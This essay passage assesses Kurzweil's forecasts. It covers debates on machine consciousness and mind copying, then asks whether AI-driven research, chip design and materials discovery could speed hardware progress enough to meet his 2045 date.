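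Kurzweil's doubts about measuring consciousness apply here too. A high Φ shows only that a system is integrated, and the link between integration and experience is an assumption. In 2014 Scott Aaronson, who had doubted Kurzweil's dates, argued that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Many scientists think this shows that the theory is wrong, though he can fairly reply that intuition is a poor guide to unfamiliar systems. In 2025 a large group of laboratories published a test of the theory and one of its main rivals, and some results went against each.

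### Seth on life and consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that the missing ingredient is life. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he makes a case that goes roughly like this:

1. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, but what a neuron does is bound up with its chemistry, its use of energy and its constant repair of itself.
2. There may therefore be no program in the brain that another machine could run.
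3. The brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive, which it does by predicting and regulating such things as heartbeat and temperature.
4. Emotions, and the sense of being a self, grow out of this regulation.
5. Consciousness therefore probably depends on being alive, and computation alone is unlikely to produce it.

Seth presents this view as more plausible than the alternative, but not as proven. He regards intelligence and consciousness as different things, so the view does not rule out an intelligent digital computer.

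Kurzweil had rejected a similar view in his letter about Searle, calling it a "biology-centric" belief that people would abandon as they had other human-centred beliefs. That predicts a change in opinion but doesn't answer Seth's reasons. Functionalists, who think that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, can ask which feature of life consciousness requires. Bacteria use energy and repair themselves, and few people think they are conscious. If the required feature is regulating a body, a robot that monitored its battery and protected itself from damage might qualify. Seth can answer that the robot could stop monitoring its battery without falling apart, whereas a cell that stops maintaining itself dies. This difference is real, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on it.

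If Seth is right, conscious machines would need a substrate unlike nearly everything on Kurzweil's list of successors to silicon. Nanotube and optical computers, like silicon ones, are not alive. The closest candidates would be clumps of living neurons, or artificial materials that maintain themselves as cells do.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Kurzweil's best thought experiment bears on all these views. Surgeons replace a few of someone's neurons with electronic parts that respond to every signal as the originals did. Neither the patient nor the patient's friends notice any change. The surgeons repeat this until no biological neurons are left.

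| View | Behaviour | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Unchanged | People would accept that it remains, though no test could prove it |
| Penrose and Hameroff | Impaired, unless the parts reproduce the quantum process | Lost along with that process |
| Searle | Could be unchanged | Depends on whether the parts share the causal powers of neurons |
| Integrated information theory | Unchanged | Depends on how the parts are physically connected |
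| Seth | Perhaps unchanged, if such parts are possible | Probably lost |

Chalmers argued that consciousness would remain. If it faded as the operation went on, the patient would at some stage see only a dull pink, say, while sincerely describing a vivid red. The patient would be reasoning normally but be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, so he concludes that experience would not fade. His opponents can point to people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind and insist that they can see. But those people have brain damage that also affects their judgement, and the patient in the thought experiment has no such damage.

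Searle argued that if the parts in this example keep someone conscious because they do physically what neurons do, Kurzweil has given up the claim that consciousness is a matter of running the right program. Integrated information theory makes the same distinction in more detail. According to the theory, separate parts that affect each other as the neurons did might preserve consciousness. If one central processor instead calculated what every neuron should do and sent out the results, consciousness would disappear, even though every muscle received the same signals.

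The thought experiment cannot show which of these views is right, because all of them except Penrose and Hameroff's predict that the patient will report feeling fine. Such an operation could refute only their view.

### Whether a copied person survives

Even a conscious copy might not be the person it came from. In 2001, Kurzweil imagined someone scanning his brain while he slept and starting up a new Ray in a machine. The new Ray would remember growing up in Queens and insist that he was the original. The old Ray would still be lying in bed, and he would not agree to die just because his pattern was safe. Searle raised the same problem by imagining a million copies and asking who would own his house and be married to his wife. The copies cannot all be the original man, because they are not the same person as one another.

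Kurzweil noticed that gradual replacement has the same result as making a copy and destroying the original, although it seems safer because there is only ever one Ray. If the copy is not him, it is unclear why replacing him slowly should help. He also noticed that the atoms in a body are constantly replaced naturally, and nobody thinks people die of that. He left the question open. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people should care about whether someone continues their memories, character and plans, as a good copy would, rather than whether that person is strictly the same one. People who find that consoling can accept Kurzweil's "mind file", but anyone else has reason to refuse the scan, however good the computer is.

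Penrose also raised the technical objection that quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state perfectly. Kurzweil answers this objection convincingly. People's quantum states change completely from one minute to the next, so a copy would be good enough if it differed from the original no more than the original changes in a minute.

A new substrate would not solve the problem of the two Rays, which is the same whether the copy runs on silicon, nanotubes or living cells. That problem matters less for the merger Kurzweil describes in his 2024 book, where people keep their brains and add artificial neurons in the cloud. On any of these views, they would remain conscious at first because their biological neurons would still be working. But Kurzweil expects the artificial part to eventually do nearly all of the thinking. If that part is not conscious, it will be a powerful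 tool attached to an ordinary mind, and nothing conscious will remain when the biological brain dies.

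## Whether AI on today's chips could produce the next hardware

A human-level AI running on ordinary chips might invent the hardware that replaces them. Both sides of the dispute about Kurzweil's hardware would then be partly right, because conventional computing would be enough for his 2029 prediction but the 2045 one would still need new kinds of hardware. AI would do the research to develop that hardware, so Kurzweil would not need to know what will succeed silicon. For this to happen by 2045, research has to go much faster once AI does it, and research has to be most of the work of producing the new hardware.

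### Which Kurzweil expects first

In 2005 Kurzweil compared human-level AI and molecular nanotechnology to the chicken and the egg. A very intelligent AI could solve the remaining design problems of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could supply the AI's hardware and the nanobots to scan the brain for its software. He expected nanotechnology around 2025 and human-level AI around 2029. The essay *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* favours the opposite order because runaway AI does not require molecular manufacturing.

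Kurzweil's 2024 book follows the same order. He now expects machines to pass the Turing test by 2029, and superhuman AI to help engineers connect brains to computers after that. He expects AI to improve itself and nanotechnology to mature in the 2030s. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he predicts in the book that engineers will be able to place individual atoms around then, and that medical nanobots will arrive within a decade of that. The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports that he also thinks progress will speed up enormously once AI development no longer needs people.

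Kurzweil predicts that transistors will have successors and that AI will help with nanotechnology, but he doesn't say that AI will invent those successors. That is a small inference from the two predictions, and it fits his 2024 book much better than his 2005 one.

Kurzweil also explained in 2005 why he left sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. He argued that a hundred people from a shopping mall, if asked to improve human intelligence, would not get far even if they could think faster. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and a million better still. He thought a machine that had just passed the Turing test would resemble the shoppers, so it would need the 2030s to acquire expertise. AI became useful to engineers before people agreed that it had reached human level, which might shorten that period.

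### The speed argument

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives what he considers the most compelling argument for a singularity. He traces it to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. It goes roughly like this:

1. Computing speed doubles after every two years of research.
2. Once computers match human researchers, they do the research.
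3. When their speed has doubled, they do two years of research in one calendar year.
4. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

Adding up the intervals gives

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half the time left before the four-year mark, so any number of doublings fits within four years. If computers matched human researchers in 2029, their speed would become infinite in 2033, twelve years before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

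Hutter thinks physics will probably rule out infinite speed, but that computers could improve so much before reaching those limits that the result would be close enough. Predictions that something will become infinite by a certain date have a poor record, though. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a famous 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026.

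Kurzweil needs only a finite increase in computing power. At the recent rate of improvement, about 35 more doublings in computing per dollar after 2029 would reach his 2045 level of 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. In the speed argument, the thirty-fifth doubling takes about four milliseconds. Nobody can build a computer that quickly, so the pattern must break down by that point.

The argument depends on three unstated premises: research is the only thing that takes time, each doubling requires the same amount of research, and a computer twice as fast does research twice as fast.

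### Diminishing returns

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expects machines to surpass human intelligence but doubts that runaway growth in their intelligence will follow. One of his reasons is that AI systems have usually improved easily at first and then with great difficulty. A machine could improve itself forever and still stay below a fixed limit. If it gained half of its original ability, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, it would never become twice as good as when it started. The speed argument uses the same kind of series, but with shrinking waiting times instead of shrinking gains.

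In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that shrinking gains need not add up to a finite total. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. He adds that a better system might find more valuable improvements, so the gains might not shrink.

Yampolskiy is right that diminishing returns do not prove there is a ceiling, but the harmonic series grows extremely slowly. A machine that followed it would need 12,367 generations to become ten times as capable as it was at the start, and about 10⁴³ to become a hundred times as capable. At one generation a day, the tenfold gain would take 34 years. Both examples are only illustrations, and the answer depends on how quickly returns diminish in practice.

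Thorstad argues that research gets harder because the easiest discoveries are made first, just as the easiest fish in a pond are caught first. He argues that employing AI would not help with this, because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard to make. He cites a study by Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research.

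An eighteenfold fall does not defeat the speed argument. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those years, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the speed of research doubles with each doubling of transistors, it rises much faster than the amount of research needed.

Thorstad's more important objection draws on work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Each doubling of computing speed might likewise add only a fixed amount to the speed of research. The table shows how long 35 doublings take under different assumptions, if the first takes two years.

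| Assumption | Time for 35 doublings |
|---|---|
| Research stays at its present pace | 70 years |
| Research speed doubles with computing speed | 4 years |
| The same, but each doubling takes 14 percent more research than the last | 4.7 years |
| Research speed rises by a fixed amount with each doubling | 8.3 years |
| Research speed rises by a fixed amount, and each doubling takes 14 percent more research | 63 years |

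Either objection alone leaves enough time before 2045, but together they remove nearly all the benefit of handing research to machines. In the last row, progress speeds up for the first few doublings, then slows again as the growing difficulty overtakes the growing speed. The models are simple, and chess scores are a doubtful guide to skill at designing computers. Still, the models show that Kurzweil's date depends heavily on how well computing power converts into useful ideas, which nobody has measured for this kind of research.

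### Factories and experiments

The table assumes that only research takes time. Hutter himself notes that factories have to build the new computers from blueprints supplied by AI. Thorstad lists other slow steps, including mining materials, constructing plants, making their equipment and supplying energy. By Amdahl's law, speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole process at most ten times as fast.

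A small fixed delay in each doubling is enough to miss the 2045 date. If research takes only four years in all, 12 of the 16 years between 2029 and 2045 remain for everything else, or about four months for each of the 35 doublings. An advanced chip typically spends around three months in the factory, even when its design is finished and the production line already exists. If each doubling were delayed by six months, all 35 would take 21.5 years, including the research, and computers would reach Kurzweil's level in about 2050.

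Experiments cause similar delays. A researcher who thought a thousand times faster than a person would experience a three-month wait for a test chip as 250 years. Hutter argues that speeding up an agent without speeding up its surroundings gives it more time to think about each observation. The extra time should lead to better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much the agent can work out from the same information.

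Simulation might replace many of these experiments, and it already does in ordinary chip design, where engineers understand very well how silicon behaves. It is less dependable for new substrates. Researchers found many of the problems with nanotube transistors, such as drift with age, by making and testing devices.

A new kind of computer could help by delivering many doublings at once. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. If each new kind of computer needed a new type of factory and took four years to introduce, four could be introduced between 2029 and 2045, and each would have to make computing about 430 times cheaper. Past replacements did not bring such large gains at once. The transistor was only moderately better than the vacuum tube when it took over, and most of its advantage came from decades of refinement.

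### Three ways for AI to speed up AI

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips and, with robots, build more chips and the factories that make them. Each loop could in principle make progress accelerate, alone or with the others.

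The software loop has the shortest delays, because a better program can run immediately on existing computers. It still needs computing power for experiments, and a million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips. Improving chip technology takes longer, since someone has to manufacture and test each design, and expanding production takes the longest.

In the sequence position, software comes first and could turn a human-level AI into an excellent engineer without changing the hardware. The engineer would then have to work through the slower loops. A new substrate probably needs both, because a new device is of little use without a factory that can make it cheaply. Nanotubes have a small advantage here because SkyWater has already made them in a silicon chip plant.

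Yampolskiy says that a system that buys more memory gets better at its tasks, but he doesn't count this as recursive self-improvement unless the system can engineer a faster type of memory. AI companies have so far grown mainly by buying more chips and improving their software. The sequence position depends on AI doing the kind of engineering Yampolskiy describes.

### AI in chip design

The best-known case of AI designing chips is Google's AlphaChip. A chip contains large blocks, mostly memory, which engineers must arrange so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time, gets a score for the finished layout and learns from it, much as a program learns a board game. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those of human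 experts in less than six hours.

Other researchers soon challenged this. A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, tried to reproduce the method and found that older algorithms and commercial software usually did as well or better. Markov, whose survey of computing's limits is discussed above, also argued that the original comparisons were unsound. Google's team replied that the San Diego group had skipped the stage in which AlphaChip learns from earlier chips, and had given it much less computing power than Google had used. Both sides had interests at stake, since AlphaChip was Google's own method and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. The journal Nature reviewed Google's paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

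Google uses AlphaChip in designing its products, and says that for the TPU v6e the system placed 25 blocks with wires 6.2 percent shorter than in human designers' layouts. That is a worthwhile saving, but placing blocks is one of many steps in making a chip, and Kurzweil's schedule requires the cost of computing to halve every five or six months.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, comes closer to a feedback loop. It uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the changes that score best in automatic tests. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and the designers adopted the simplification. It also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1 percent. Gemini models were among those proposing the changes, so the AI helped to improve its own training. In 2016 Walsh wrote that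 deep-learning algorithms had not improved themselves and that people had made every advance. By 2025 that was no longer quite true, but a 1 percent gain is far from a runaway process.

### How much research AI leads

AI companies report that AI contributes much more to their own research. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

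The increase is remarkable, but doing a quarter of the work does not make research much faster overall. If the 26 percent were a share of research time and Claude did that part instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps people with the rest, or smaller, if the tasks left to people are the ones that limit the pace.

Software development offers some evidence of such hold-ups. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

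In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would fit Kurzweil's timetable.

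Independent evidence is scarcer and less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both sets of results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the agents' judgement about what counts as a good result lagged behind their technical skill.

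A feedback loop sustains itself when each improvement speeds up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next, without needing ever more people and money. In a September 2026 analysis, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops in AI are not yet that strong. This fits the earlier estimate that larger budgets and longer training account for nearly half of recent progress. But their conclusion describes the present, and a share that rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months could quickly change it.

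### Better silicon or something new

Almost all this evidence concerns software and silicon chips. AlphaChip arranges blocks on ordinary chips, AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit on one such chip, and Claude leads research on AI. There is much less evidence that AI can develop a new computing substrate, and it comes mainly from materials science and quantum computing.

In 2023 Google DeepMind used a neural network called GNoME to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures, and judged 380,000 of them to be stable. About 52,000 have layers like those of graphene, the flat sheet of carbon that forms a nanotube when rolled up, and some might be useful in electronics. But predicting that a material can exist does not show how to make it, let alone how to turn it into billions of identical switches.

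Researchers at Berkeley built a robotic laboratory to try to close that gap. In the same year they reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, choosing recipes with the help of AI and adjusting them when they failed. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The laboratory did show that a machine can run experiments day and night, which an AI would need in order to develop hardware without waiting for people.

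AI has made a clearer contribution to quantum computers. Google's AlphaQubit, a neural network from 2024, identifies which errors have occurred in a group of noisy qubits. In tests on data from a real quantum processor, it made about 30 percent fewer mistakes than a fast conventional method and 6 percent fewer than a very slow one. It was still too slow to correct a superconducting machine as it ran. AlphaQubit runs on conventional chips, so it is a small example of today's computers helping to develop another kind. However, quantum computers would not make the calculations Kurzweil has in mind cheaper.
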